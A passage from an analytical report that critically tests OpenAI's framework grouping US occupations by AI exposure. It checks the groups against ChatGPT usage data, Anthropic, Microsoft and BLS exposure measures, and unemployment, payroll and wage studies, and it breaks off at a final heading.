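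Richmond argues from the uneven overhang that adoption is limited by human necessity, demand and institutional friction as well as by what AI can do. The figures support this only weakly. The high-risk group has the largest overhang mainly because it has the most exposed work. If the need for a person held back the use of AI, the reorganizing group should realize less of its potential than the high-risk group. It does, but only by four percentage points, and misclassified legal or medical conversations could account for some of that difference.

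The comparison still provides a modest check on the 2023 ratings. People use ChatGPT more for work in occupations rated as exposed, even though the ratings predate the conversations by two years. But a simple ranking by exposure would pass the same test, so the framework's main additions, human necessity and demand, need other evidence.

### The "three times" claim

OpenAI's best-known usage finding is that ChatGPT use is about three times as high in the occupations most at risk as in a comparison group. Published accounts of the finding differ on what that group is.

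In the report's key takeaways, Richmond compares the high-risk group with "jobs facing less immediate pressure". If this means only the group with less immediate change, the ratio from her figures is about 3.7 (23.8 ÷ 6.4). If it also includes the jobs that will reorganize, the ratio is about 2.6. Either ratio could loosely be described as three.

The published figures do not support the web summary's claim that use in the most at-risk occupations is three times that of "the workforce more broadly". The average for all four groups is 13.5%, and the high-risk group's figure is only about 1.8 times that. Excluding the high-risk jobs from the average raises the ratio only to about 2.1. OpenAI may have used a different measure of use for the summary.

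Axios described the finding as a difference between workers, saying that those in the most vulnerable jobs apply AI to three times as many "relevant" tasks as those in less exposed ones. This could mislead readers who take "relevant" to mean tasks AI could help with. The share of those tasks that shows up in ChatGPT use is 26% in the high-risk group and 23% in the group with less immediate change, a ratio of only about 1.1.

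The 3.7 is the product of two ratios. High-risk jobs have 3.3 times as much theoretically exposed work as jobs with less immediate change, and the share of that work covered by ChatGPT use is about 1.1 times as large. Nearly all of the difference therefore reflects how much of each job the 2023 raters thought AI could help with.

### Whose use the measure counts

Neither version of the claim shows what workers in high-risk jobs do, because OpenAI did not observe or infer any user's occupation for this measure. Richmond linked ChatGPT use to occupations only through their tasks. When someone asks ChatGPT to reconcile two sets of accounts, the conversation raises the score of every occupation that includes that task, whether the person asking is a bookkeeper, a shop owner or a sales manager.

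OpenAI's later report *Work at the Frontier* (July 2026) shows that this matters. Chin and Richmond used messages from the individual accounts of people who had stated their department and role when they signed up for ChatGPT Business. A model matched each message to an O*NET work activity, and the researchers compared that activity with the sender's stated role.

Generic work accounted for 61.5% of the messages, tasks from the sender's own occupation for 21.8%, and tasks from other occupations for 16.8%. Among the specialized messages, 43.5% involved another occupation's tasks, so guessing a sender's occupation from the task would be wrong that often.

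The share was 75% for designers, 69% for human-resources staff, 56% for legal staff and 53% for marketers. A measure based on tasks alone would count more than half of the specialized messages from legal staff towards other people's jobs.

Some details of the method probably make the 43.5% too low. Chin and Richmond count an activity as part of a person's own occupation if its description is merely similar to one on the official list. They also leave out specialized messages that fit none of the eight fields they study, such as those about healthcare. But the figure also depends on what counts as generic. If all generic messages counted as the sender's own work, only about one message in six would cross a boundary.

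The errors do not simply cancel out, because people outside a field use ChatGPT for some kinds of tasks much more than others. Marketing tasks make up 8.9% of the messages from people in other fields, engineering tasks 7.4%, and design tasks only 1.7%. A measure like realized exposure therefore attributes a lot of outsiders' use to marketers and programmers, but little to designers. This could be another reason the growth group, which includes software developers, scores higher than its exposure would suggest.

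People outside finance also use ChatGPT for financial work. Calculating financial data was among the three most common finance tasks in every other field, so some of the use credited to accountants and bookkeepers probably comes from people who do neither job.

For a forecast of employment, this is only partly a flaw. A bookkeeper who uses ChatGPT to finish the accounts faster and a shop owner who uses it instead of paying a bookkeeper look the same in the data, and both reduce the bookkeeping hours needed. Realized exposure measures which tasks people bring to ChatGPT better than it measures which workers have adopted it. But the bookkeeper loses the client only when the shop owner uses ChatGPT instead.

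### Whether people keep doing other jobs' tasks

Chatterji told Axios, in *Workers are crossing job boundaries with AI, OpenAI research shows* (2026), that AI is probably already making the boundaries between jobs more flexible. The July data can't establish this because they don't include how the same people divided their work before they had ChatGPT. Staff in small firms have always done many kinds of work, and among people with a typical volume of messages, 18.9% of messages from workspaces with two to five seats crossed a job boundary, compared with 16.3% from workspaces with more than 100 seats.

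OpenAI's September follow-up, *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026), looked at whether people return to these tasks and found that some become a regular part of how people use AI. The Chinese financial news agency 财联社 gave the main figures in *OpenAI最新研究：打工“牛马”用上AI 工作不知不觉变多了？* (2026). The researchers analysed more than 1.5 million work-related messages sent by US users from April to July 2026 and followed about 6,200 workers over the same period. Tasks from other occupations that a worker had already tried made up 13.1% of their AI work in April and 25.9% in July.

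Part of this increase is automatic, because the list of tasks a person has tried can only get longer, so more of their later use will fall on it even if their habits stay the same. A comparison with similar workers is more convincing. People who had used AI for a particular outside task one month had a 23.6% chance of using it for that task the next month, compared with 8.4% for similar workers who had not. Trying a task is clearly associated with repeating it, although more than three quarters of the time people did not return to it the following month.

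Colleagues seem to make less difference. 财联社 reports that 3.1% of workers took up an outside task the month after a colleague had used AI for it, compared with 2.5% where no colleague had. Workers in the same office face similar demands, so this gap may not come from copying one another.

The follow-up suggests that the mismatch between tasks and occupations in realized exposure is unlikely to go away as people get used to ChatGPT. If tasks from outside people's occupations become part of their regular duties, O*NET's task lists will describe their jobs less and less accurately until its surveys record the change.

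### Who is missing from the conversations

Even if every message were matched to the right job, the data would cover only people who use ChatGPT. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) shows how much this can distort research based on chat logs. Computer and mathematical occupations account for 32% of conversations on the consumer version of Anthropic's Claude but only 3.4% of US employment. Food preparation workers account for 0.7% of conversations but 8.8% of employment. A measure built from such logs mixes up how useful AI is for a job with how many people in that job use the platform.

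Yin and Ogut tested what this does to estimates of AI's effect on employment. They used 13.1 million survey records from 2015 to 2024 and changed only the source of the usage data. Measures based on Claude and Microsoft's Copilot both linked higher exposure to lower employment after 2022. When they gave each occupation its actual weight in the workforce, the estimate shrank by 42% with the Copilot data and by 93% with the Claude data, leaving the Claude estimate statistically indistinguishable from zero.

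Replacing data from Claude's consumer version with data from its business channel also reversed the sign of the estimated effect in every release that had both. The underlying task ratings were the same, so Yin and Ogut attribute the change to the different mix of users.

These percentages do not carry over directly to OpenAI's framework, because Yin and Ogut did not reweight any ChatGPT logs, and Richmond uses realized exposure to compare groups rather than to estimate an effect on employment. But her measure is open to the same kind of bias, and dividing by a task's share of US working time does not remove it. If few cooks use ChatGPT, tasks that mainly cooks do will have a low share of conversations and a low score, even if the cooks who do use it find it very helpful. The cap limits the opposite problem, where a task scores too high because its workers are overrepresented among users,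 but it does not raise scores that are too low.

The group with less immediate change, which includes many food-service workers, is probably affected most. Its 6.4% figure could be low partly because fewer of its workers have accounts. OpenAI could begin to test this by using the stated roles from ChatGPT Business to calculate use in each field, then weighting the fields by employment. But those data cover only eight mostly office-based fields, so OpenAI could not use them to test it for kitchen or construction workers.

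Chat logs may also miss the changes that matter most for the high-risk group. Yin and Ogut point out that usage data are better at showing AI helping the people who use it than AI replacing workers. If a company connects a model to its invoicing system and stops hiring data-entry clerks, the invoices never appear in consumer conversations. Realized exposure could stay flat or fall while automation spreads.

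Bick and colleagues' survey, which includes people who don't use AI, found that workers in management and professional jobs were the most likely to use it, especially those in business, finance and computing. Clerical and administrative workers used it less than their exposure scores would predict, perhaps because of limited technical skills or rules about private data. Yet Richmond identifies office and administrative jobs as one of the areas where AI use is growing. Both findings can be true if people in other occupations do much of the clerical work that involves ChatGPT.

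The consumer conversations date from 2025, which adds to the uncertainty. They do not cover the longer jobs that people have since begun handing to agents. Johnston and colleagues found that the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth outside its original audience of software developers. Inside OpenAI, Codex has largely replaced ChatGPT for work. Conversations on consumer accounts may therefore cover a shrinking share of the heaviest users' work with AI.

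Outsiders can now check part of the calculation with the work-activity data that OpenAI released in October. A researcher could divide each activity's share of US use by its share of US working time, apply the cap and add up the results for each occupation. The result would be coarser than Richmond's and would lack the same information about who is using ChatGPT. But it would show how much the cap matters, and repeating the calculation with later data would show whether use is spreading to new kinds of work or growing mainly where it was already common.

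## Checking the groups against other measures of exposure to AI

Three other rankings of US occupations provide a check on OpenAI's groups. Anthropic built one from the use of its Claude models, and Microsoft built one from conversations with its Copilot chatbot. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) built the third by combining both with older ratings. These rankings can test OpenAI's answer to the first question, how much of a job AI could do, but not its judgements about human necessity and demand, which they do not measure.

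### Anthropic's observed exposure

In *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), the Anthropic economists Massenkoff and McCrory introduced a measure called observed exposure. A task counts if the 2023 ratings by Eloundou and colleagues show that a language model, alone or with extra software, could halve the time the task takes, and if the task appears often enough in work-related use of Claude. The usage data are from August and November 2025 and cover conversations in Claude's own app and requests that other software sends to Claude automatically.

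A task that passes both tests counts in full if people have automated it, and half if they use Claude as an assistant. Massenkoff and McCrory then weight each task by the time it takes up in the job:

**observed exposure = sum over tasks that pass both tests of: share of the job's time × (1 if automated, ½ if assisted)**

Suppose a bookkeeping clerk spends 20% of the week on a task that companies have automated with Claude and 30% on tasks where people use it as an assistant. Another 10% goes to a task that Claude could speed up but that rarely appears in the data, and AI cannot help with the remaining 40%. The clerk's observed exposure is 20 + (30 ÷ 2) = 35%, because tasks where Claude assists count half. OpenAI's theoretical exposure would be 20 + 30 + 10 = 60%.

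Assisted use gets half weight because Massenkoff and McCrory believe automated use is more likely to displace workers. If assisted use counted in full, the clerk would score 50%. They acknowledge making judgement calls at every step, but report that the ranking of jobs hardly changes under other choices.

OpenAI's realized exposure is a similar measure, but it gives rarer tasks partial credit and does not discount assisted use. It also covers only consumer conversations, which matters for customer service representatives because their main tasks increasingly appear in the automated requests to Claude.

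They have the second-highest observed exposure, at 70.1%, behind computer programmers at 74.5% and ahead of data entry keyers at 67.1%, according to figures reported by The Decoder. About 30% of workers, including cooks and bartenders, have a score of zero because their tasks were too rare in the data. A low score can also mean that people have not yet started using AI for tasks it could do. For example, authorizing prescription refills counts as fully exposed in the 2023 ratings, but Massenkoff and McCrory did not see Claude doing it.

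The high score for data entry keyers is surprising because *AI Exposure vs. Realized AI Usage* (Adhikari, 2026), which also used Anthropic data, found far less Claude use in data entry than exposure ratings would predict. The results differ partly because Adhikari used an earlier data release and measured each occupation's share of all Claude use, over 13% of which went to programmers and software developers. Observed exposure instead counts a task once it appears often enough. Keyers have one main task, entering data from documents, so once that task counts, their score is high even if the task makes up a small part of Claude use.

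Massenkoff and McCrory also compared their scores with the government's employment projections for 2024 to 2034. Projected growth was 0.6 percentage points lower for every 10-point increase in observed exposure, but showed no link with the 2023 ratings alone. The link with observed exposure is weak support for the measure, since they note that past government projections added little to a simple extension of existing trends.

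### Unemployment and hiring in exposed jobs

In the same paper, Massenkoff and McCrory test whether AI has already put people out of work, using the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate. They compared the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure to the 30% who had none. Since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, unemployment has risen slightly more in the exposed group, but the difference is indistinguishable from zero. They also found no clear effect when they moved the cut-off for high exposure or used unemployment insurance claims instead of the survey.

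The test can detect a difference of about one percentage point. If unemployment in the exposed group doubled from 3% to 6%, as the national rate doubled from 5% to 10% in the 2007–2009 recession, the test should detect it. A difference of half a point could go unnoticed. The finding is therefore evidence against mass layoffs so far, but it doesn't rule out a slow decline.

There was some evidence of weaker hiring among workers aged 22 to 25. The share starting a job in a highly exposed occupation each month fell by about half a percentage point, while the share entering unexposed occupations stayed at about 2%. After ChatGPT's release, the rate of entry into exposed jobs averaged 14% lower than in 2022, a difference that was only just statistically significant. Workers over 25 showed no such decline. TechInformed reports that Anthropic corrected the hiring chart three days after publication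 because it had swapped the labels of the two groups.

Unemployment figures can miss a hiring slowdown, because young people who cannot find a first job may stay in education or stop looking. But Massenkoff and McCrory caution that some people who were not hired may have stayed in their existing jobs or found different ones.

OpenAI's framework suggests another reason for the lack of a clear effect on unemployment. The most exposed quarter of workers includes both customer service representatives and programmers. If AI reduces demand for the representatives and increases it for the programmers, the overall unemployment rate for that quarter might barely change. A test would be more informative if it separated exposed workers by how demand for their work is expected to change.

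### Microsoft's applicability score

Microsoft's measure uses Copilot conversations, rather than the 2023 ratings, to determine which activities count. In *Working with AI*, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) had a language model take about 100,000 random US conversations from the first nine months of 2024 and match each one to activities among the 332 intermediate work activities in their version of O*NET. They used another 100,000 conversations, in which users had rated an answer, to check how well the system judged success.

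They classified each conversation twice, once by what the user wanted to do and once by what the AI did. Someone who asks how to print a document wants to operate office equipment, while the AI is training a person to use equipment. In 40% of conversations, the two sets had no activities in common. The distinction matters because the AI may be doing work that another person would otherwise have done.

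An activity counts only if it makes up at least 0.05% of use. Each one that does contributes to an occupation's score as follows:

**contribution = weight in the job × success rate × share of conversations where AI could do at least a moderate part**

The final score averages the results for users' goals and for the AI's actions. Suppose an activity makes up 20% of a job, Copilot completes the task 80% of the time, and half the conversations show that it could do at least a moderate part of the activity. The activity then adds 8 points, and a job made up entirely of such activities would score only 40%.

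This is why Microsoft's scores look low next to Anthropic's. Slides from the Chicago Fed give web developers a score of 35%, which does not mean that AI can do 35% of their work. Tomlinson and colleagues recommend using the scores only to compare occupations, because the share of work counted as covered depends heavily on the minimum level of use required.

Some results are odd. In the top 20 that Information Age published from the 2025 version, passenger attendants rank third, ahead of writers, and hosts and hostesses also appear. This is probably because Copilot often provides information, which is also part of these jobs, but a passenger attendant has to provide it on board. Microsoft later classified tasks as physical or non-physical, which should reduce this problem.

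Tomlinson and colleagues do not treat a high score as a forecast of job losses, because companies whose workers become more productive could hire fewer or more of them.

### The government's four levels

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) combined these two measures with three sets of theoretical scores to place each of 831 occupations at one of four exposure levels. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, dated 27 August 2026, describes the method, which has three steps.

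1. BLS converts each source's scores into percentile ranks. An occupation with a rank of 0.80 scores higher than 80% of the occupations in that source.
2. It takes the median rank across the three theoretical sources, and separately across the two based on AI use.
3. A clustering algorithm uses the two medians to group similar occupations into low, moderate, high and very high exposure.

Three of the sources are theoretical. The first is from Eloundou and colleagues. For the second, Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues had GPT-3.5 apply Eloundou and colleagues' framework to O*NET tasks. For the third, Felten, Raj and Seamans asked survey respondents how ten uses of AI relate to the abilities that jobs require. The two sources on AI use are from Anthropic and Microsoft.

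Suppose an occupation has theoretical ranks of 0.90, 0.84 and 0.60, and usage ranks of 0.70 and 0.50. Its median theoretical rank is 0.84, and its median usage rank is 0.60, the average of the two usage ranks. The algorithm then groups the occupation with others that have similar pairs of medians.

BLS takes the median rank across all six published versions of the 2023 ratings. These include human and GPT-4 ratings, with no, half or full credit for tasks that need extra software. The BLS result therefore depends less than Richmond's on the choice to give full credit.

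The top level contains 206 occupations, about a quarter of the total. This share is of occupations rather than jobs, and it is based only on how occupations rank against one another, so it can't be compared with OpenAI's 18% of jobs at high automation risk. If AI became equally more useful in every occupation, the ranks would stay the same.

The exposure levels are also not forecasts of employment. TechInformed notes that customer service representatives and web developers are both at the very high level, but BLS projects that by 2035 employment will fall by 5% in the first occupation and grow by nearly 4% in the second. According to The News International's *High-paying jobs booming despite heavy AI exposure* (2026), more than 100 of the 206 occupations have median pay of at least $75,000 and are projected to grow.

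A projected decline in employment may have causes besides AI. For example, BLS expects employment of data entry keyers to fall by 26%, but it attributes this to mobile data capture and optical character recognition as well as AI.

### Eight occupations side by side

In the table, OpenAI's placements come from its web summary, Axios and Kollmeyer. The Anthropic figure for customer service representatives is for that occupation alone, and the others are averages for broad job categories, mostly from Euronews (2026). For computing jobs, Massenkoff and McCrory give 33% and Euronews gives 35.8%. The last column shows whether the broad category is among the seven with the highest Microsoft scores.

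| Occupation | OpenAI's group | Anthropic's observed exposure | In a top Microsoft category? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | Grow with AI (press); will reorganize (web summary) | 33–36% for computing jobs | Yes |
| Customer service representatives | High automation risk | 70% | Yes, and sixth of all occupations in 2025 |
| Bookkeeping clerks | High automation risk | 34% for office jobs | Yes |
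| Lawyers | Will reorganize | 20% for legal jobs | No |
| School teachers | Less immediate change (press); will reorganize (web summary) | 18% for education and library jobs | Yes |
| Registered nurses | Less immediate change, for healthcare as a whole (press) | Category not among the leaders | No |
| Graphic designers | Grow with AI | 19% for arts and media jobs | Yes |
| Court reporters | None named | 19% or 20%, for media or legal jobs | Yes, if counted as media jobs |

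The category averages don't show how widely occupations within a category differ. Programmers score 75% in a category that averages about a third. Court reporters have two possible figures because the official classification moved them from legal to media occupations in 2018.

**Customer service representatives** rank high on every measure, but for different reasons. Anthropic's score reflects companies using Claude to automate the representatives' tasks, while Microsoft's ranking probably reflects how often Copilot answers questions and gives advice. OpenAI also puts them at high risk, but if it counted customers' preference for talking to a person as a strong need for a human, they would move to the group that will reorganize.

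Software developers may be just as exposed, but according to press reports, OpenAI puts them in its growth group because demand for their work is elastic. Computing jobs probably stand out more in Anthropic's measure than in Microsoft's, because people use Claude for programming much more than they use Copilot for it.

**Graphic designers** belong to a category with much lower observed exposure than computing jobs, yet OpenAI puts both in the growth group. BLS notes that most of its sources focus on language and leave out image and video generation, so they may understate how much AI can do in design. The 2023 ratings did consider images, and OpenAI gives full credit for tasks that need image tools.

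Bookkeeping clerks are at high risk in OpenAI's framework, although observed exposure in office jobs averages only 34%. OpenAI uses theoretical exposure, which Massenkoff and McCrory put at 90% for office jobs at half credit. Adhikari suggests that payroll and document systems, and rules on data and software, make AI harder to adopt in clerical work. If so, the low usage would reflect a delay that better software could end.

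**Lawyers** have less observed exposure than clerks, partly because AI cannot represent clients in court. OpenAI treats legal responsibility as a separate reason to keep a person in the job, so it expects the profession to reorganize. Microsoft's score for lawyers may be low because specialized legal activities fall below its minimum level of use, even if AI does them well.

**School teachers** belong to one of Microsoft's highest-scoring categories because Copilot often explains things, which resembles teaching. We can learn little from that about managing a classroom. Anthropic's 18% also covers university lecturers and librarians, who do different work. OpenAI's two placements depend on where it sets its exposure cut-off.

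**Registered nurses** mostly provide physical care. Kollmeyer's report puts healthcare in the group with less immediate change, which would mean low exposure. But Richmond cites nurses as an example of exposed workers whose jobs stay human-led, which fits the reorganizing group better.

**Court reporters** show the sharpest contrast between theoretical exposure and actual use. They score 0.96 out of 1 on the 2023 ratings at half credit, but their job category averages only about 20% on observed exposure. Courts that automate transcripts generally use speech-recognition software, which doesn't show up in chatbot conversations. Low Claude use is therefore a poor measure of the risk to this job.

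### Shared sources behind the measures

The best-known measures of exposure to AI share much of their data, so they may agree because they make the same mistakes. EIG (2025), a study of AI and employment, gives its findings "added weight" because they hold across five measures of exposure. This is reasonable if the five measures can make different mistakes.

| Measure | Data from O*NET | Link to the 2023 ratings | Data on AI use |
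|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework | Tasks and activities | Source of its exposure scores | ChatGPT, for comparison |
| Eisfeldt and colleagues | Tasks | Same framework, applied by GPT-3.5 | None |
| Felten and colleagues | Abilities | None | None |
| Anthropic | Tasks | Decide which tasks can count | Claude |
| Microsoft | Activities | None | Copilot |
| BLS | All of the above types | Three of its five sources | Claude and Copilot |

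If the 2023 raters wrongly marked a task as unexposed, that task adds nothing to OpenAI's theoretical exposure, OpenAI's realized exposure or Anthropic's observed exposure. The three measures then agree because they share the same error, so their agreement is not independent evidence that the rating is correct.

The BLS method reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Two of its three theoretical sources use the same definition of exposure, so they will often give similar ranks. If an occupation ranks at 0.90 and 0.86 in those two and at 0.40 in the third, the median is 0.86, and the third source, which uses a different method, has almost no influence.

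A long list of measures can exaggerate the amount of evidence. Adhikari compares seven measures, but they rest on only four studies, because two come from Eloundou and colleagues, two come from Eisfeldt and colleagues, and one is a composite of the other six. The measures' rankings of 586 occupations correlated with Claude use at 0.49 to 0.64, and no measure explained more than about 13% of the variation in the amount of use.

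Microsoft's score is a better test of the 2023 ratings because it does not use them. Tomlinson and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 between the two across occupations and 0.91 across broad occupation groups. At the occupation level, each therefore accounts for about half of the variation in the other. The measures agree well on whether office jobs are more exposed than construction jobs, but less well on which office jobs are most exposed. OpenAI's first test relies on such finer distinctions for jobs near its cut-off.

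Microsoft's score also had the lowest rank correlation with Claude use in Adhikari's comparison, at 0.49, although it was the only one of the original six measures built from chatbot conversations. Data from one chatbot are evidently a poor guide to the use of another, and both datasets leave out people who use neither chatbot.

Anthropic's data provide another partial check on the 2023 ratings. Before Massenkoff and McCrory applied the ratings as a filter, only 3% of Claude use was for tasks rated as unexposed. This suggests that the raters missed few of the tasks people commonly use Claude for, but it does not show that AI halves the time needed for the tasks they marked as exposed.

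The measures also share the weakness of treating the parts of a job as independent. BLS warns that all five of its sources do this, so adding more measures of the same kind would not fix the problem.

### What OpenAI adds and what it leaves out

Of these measures, only OpenAI's framework gives a reason why software developers should do better than customer service representatives. Its reason is that lower prices should increase demand for software more than demand for customer service.

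The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) covers demand in its employment projections, which are separate from its exposure levels. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* explains that the projections start from historical trends and assume that technology will keep progressing at its past pace. BLS staff adjust them for AI only where they find convincing evidence.

The BLS projections point in the same direction as OpenAI's groups for some large occupations. BLS expects computer and mathematical jobs to grow by 7% by 2035 and office and administrative jobs to shrink by 4%, a loss of 752,100 jobs. But OpenAI looks only two or three years ahead, and the BLS projections reflect many causes besides AI. BLS also assumes that technology will progress at its historical pace, which looks cautious given how fast AI improved in 2026.

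BLS projections can include changes in demand unrelated to price. For example, forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction platform, expect the ageing US population to increase the need for nurses more than AI reduces it by doing administrative tasks. OpenAI's elasticity would not include this increase. An occupation could therefore grow even if its net employment effect in the framework is negative.

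BLS is more open than OpenAI about its exposure levels. It explains how it combines its five sources (OpenAI uses one) and offers a data file for download. It also reports that 211 of the 4,155 scores it needed were missing, and that it predicted them from other sources and each occupation's broad group. Anthropic publishes its scores for tasks and jobs, and Microsoft publishes its results.

BLS does not name the clustering algorithm in its description of the method, so an outsider might not be able to reproduce every boundary. But its data file shows which cluster BLS assigned each occupation to.

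### Whether workers could find another job

Losing a job does less harm to someone who can easily find another. In *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, Manning and Aguirre (2026) measured how easily workers could do so, which they call adaptive capacity. Their index combines worker characteristics that help people change jobs, and covers 356 occupations that employ 95.9% of the US workforce.

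*Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, Brookings, 2026) reports that about 70% of highly exposed workers are in occupations with above-median adaptive capacity. That is 26.5 million of the 37.1 million people in the most exposed quarter of the workforce.

This fits Massenkoff and McCrory's finding that the most exposed workers earn 47% more on average than those with no observed exposure, and are almost four times as likely to have a graduate degree. A financial analyst who loses their job is likely to have more options than a receptionist who loses theirs.

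The January version of the study counts 6.1 million workers who are both highly exposed and poorly placed to adapt. A later version, which Manning and Aguirre published as a book chapter, counts only 3.3 million, or 2.5% of the workforce in their sample. The size of this group is therefore quite uncertain. The chapter finds that these workers are concentrated in clerical, administrative support and assistant jobs.

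Many of these jobs resemble the examples in OpenAI's high-risk group, such as data entry and bookkeeping. The framework assesses pressure on employment rather than harm to workers, so it would classify these jobs the same way even if every clerk had savings and good job prospects nearby. Adaptive capacity, by contrast, describes how well workers could cope after losing a job, but not how likely they are to lose it.

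Both measures also assess each occupation separately, although people often use one job to reach a better one. Workshift reports on research from Brookings and the nonprofit Opportunity@Work into clerical, administrative and customer service jobs that workers without a degree use in this way. If employers stop hiring for these jobs, a shop assistant hoping to move into an office could lose that chance, even though the framework classifies the shop assistant's own job as under less immediate pressure.

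## Checking the groups against employment data

The framework is about employment, so jobs data should eventually provide its best test. Richmond made a first attempt by comparing unemployment in the four groups at the start of 2024 and the start of 2026. Unemployment rose in all four, and most in the group where she expects the least immediate change.

### Unemployment in the four groups

Richmond took her data from the Current Population Survey, the same household survey that Massenkoff and McCrory used. She assigned employed people to a group by their current occupation, and unemployed people by their most recent one. She then calculated the share of each group that was unemployed each month, using the survey's weights to represent the whole population.

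| Occupation group | First quarter of 2024 | First quarter of 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High automation risk | 3.3% | 3.6% | +0.3 points |
| Will reorganize | 2.9% | 3.2% | +0.3 points |
| Grow with AI | 3.5% | 3.8% | +0.3 points |
| Less immediate change | 4.5% | 5.1% | +0.6 points |

The high-risk group and the growth group had the same increase, although under the framework they should diverge. Richmond concludes that AI is still difficult to link clearly to the overall labour market, but that this could change rapidly. In its web summary, OpenAI writes that the early evidence "does not show a simple displacement pattern." That describes the table fairly, but the table can neither confirm nor refute the grouping.

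The comparison starts more than a year after ChatGPT's release, so the 2024 figures already include any earlier effect. It ends just before Richmond published the framework, so it doesn't cover the two to three years the framework is about. The differences are small, and she gives no margins of error. When Massenkoff and McCrory ran a similar test on exposed workers, the smallest difference they could detect was about one percentage point.

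### Why unemployment is a weak test

Richmond does not control for the business cycle. The group with less immediate change includes many construction and restaurant workers, whose jobs depend heavily on interest rates and consumer spending. Suppose an ordinary slowdown added 0.6 points to unemployment in that group but only 0.1 points in the high-risk group. AI could then have caused the remaining 0.2 points of the high-risk group's increase, and the table would look the same. A better test would compare each group's increase with its changes in unemployment during slowdowns before ChatGPT.

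People who change occupations also make the employment data harder to interpret. A bookkeeper who loses an office job and finds work in a restaurant counts as employed in the group with less immediate change. If the restaurant then closes, the bookkeeper counts as unemployed in that group. Office job losses could therefore add to unemployment in the group that the framework classifies as safest for now.

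New entrants may not appear in the table, because Richmond's method groups people by their most recent occupation and someone who has never had a job doesn't have one. This matters because new graduates are among the first to notice when employers stop hiring. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, found that employment soon after graduation fell by 5 percentage points among graduates with the most AI-exposed majors. Their initial earnings fell by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors.

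Slower hiring can also shrink an occupation without raising its unemployment rate much. Suppose an occupation has 965 people in work and 35 looking for it, so its unemployment rate is 3.5%. Over two years, 100 workers retire or move to other occupations, and employers replace none of them. If 35 people are still looking for work, the rate is now 35 ÷ 900 = 3.9%. Employment has fallen by more than 10%, but the unemployment rate has risen by only 0.4 points, about as much as in Richmond's table.

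### Fewer young workers in exposed jobs

Payroll records count jobs, so they can reveal a hiring slowdown that unemployment figures miss. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records from ADP to follow employment at the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. Their sample includes 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month. They ranked occupations by GPT-4's 2023 exposure ratings, with half weight for tasks that need extra software, and divided the occupations into five levels.

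They found no widespread loss of jobs. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. In the most exposed fifth of occupations it grew by about 4%.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed levels and grew by about 10% in the other three. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report this as a 19% gap, because a group that shrinks from 100 workers to 89 ends up 19% smaller than one that grows from 100 to 110. By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. They found no comparable gap among experienced workers.

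About half of the 19% gap comes from growth in less exposed occupations, and employers mostly reduced hiring rather than letting more people go, so the figure does not mean that a fifth of young workers lost their jobs. Base pay changed little.

A gap of this size can be hard to see in figures for a whole occupation. If a tenth of an occupation's workers are aged 22 to 25, a 19% shortfall among them reduces its total employment by only 1.9%. OpenAI's framework gives each occupation a single label, so it cannot show a difference between age groups either.

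The study supports Richmond's view that exposure alone is too blunt a measure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's data to separate occupations where people mainly use Claude to automate tasks from those where they mainly use it as an aid. Young workers' employment fell mostly in occupations with more automation. Where Claude mainly assisted people, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. However, OpenAI's framework divides exposed jobs by human necessity and demand rather than by how people use AI, so this result doesn't show that OpenAI chose the right way to divide them.

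Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI can replace knowledge from textbooks and written procedures more easily than knowledge gained through practice. For example, new accountants know the rules, but they learn from experience which clients' figures to doubt. This could explain why the decline is limited to young workers. If so, employers in an occupation could keep their current staff while hiring fewer beginners.

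There are good reasons for caution about the 19%. The gap shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for the education that occupations require, and some differences between exposed and less exposed jobs began before ChatGPT. National surveys also show a smaller gap. The ADP sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, and it lacks job titles for about 30% of workers, though filling in the missing titles where possible made little difference. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), adds that estimates which account for changes in each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the choice of method.

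### Lower pay with no clear fall in employment

Employers could also respond to AI by paying less rather than hiring fewer people. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, looked for both effects in 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. They work at the investment firm Apollo Global Management, which published the study in July.

Edlich and Slok used a difference-in-differences design, which compares how pay changed in highly exposed occupations with how it changed in other occupations. They counted an occupation as highly exposed if it scored at least 0.5 on a measure built from Claude use. For example, if pay in both groups had grown at the same rate before AI, then rose by 3% in the exposed group and 10% in the other, the estimated effect would be a 7-percentage-point reduction in pay growth.

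They report a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in highly exposed occupations after 2023, and no detectable effect on employment. The wage figure could mean that pay ended up 6.7% lower than it would have been, or that the growth rate was 6.7% smaller, which would be a tiny loss. The first reading seems right because they estimate a total loss of $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers. That is about $4,800 each, or 6.7% of a salary of about $72,000.

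Edlich and Slok interpret this as firms keeping the gains from AI by holding down pay. If they are right, jobs in OpenAI's growth group are less likely to grow, because that growth depends largely on savings reaching customers as lower prices.

But AI may not be the cause. The estimated loss in pay is 24.3% for service workers and 10.7% for the lowest-paid quarter of occupations, while the effect for top earners is not significant. Many service jobs involve little work that a chatbot can do, so such a large loss suggests that something else was also holding down pay. The design removes lasting differences between occupations and changes that affect all of them equally, but not changes unrelated to AI that affected the exposed occupations more after 2023.

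The Apollo and ADP studies both found that AI has not caused a large fall in total employment, but their results on pay differ. This may be partly because the ADP study measured base pay in a sample with many large firms, while the Apollo study compared real wages across occupations. The 5.8 million affected workers in the Apollo study are also a small part of the roughly 80 million people in OpenAI's three exposed groups, so its result does not test those groups.

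### The missing white-collar jobs

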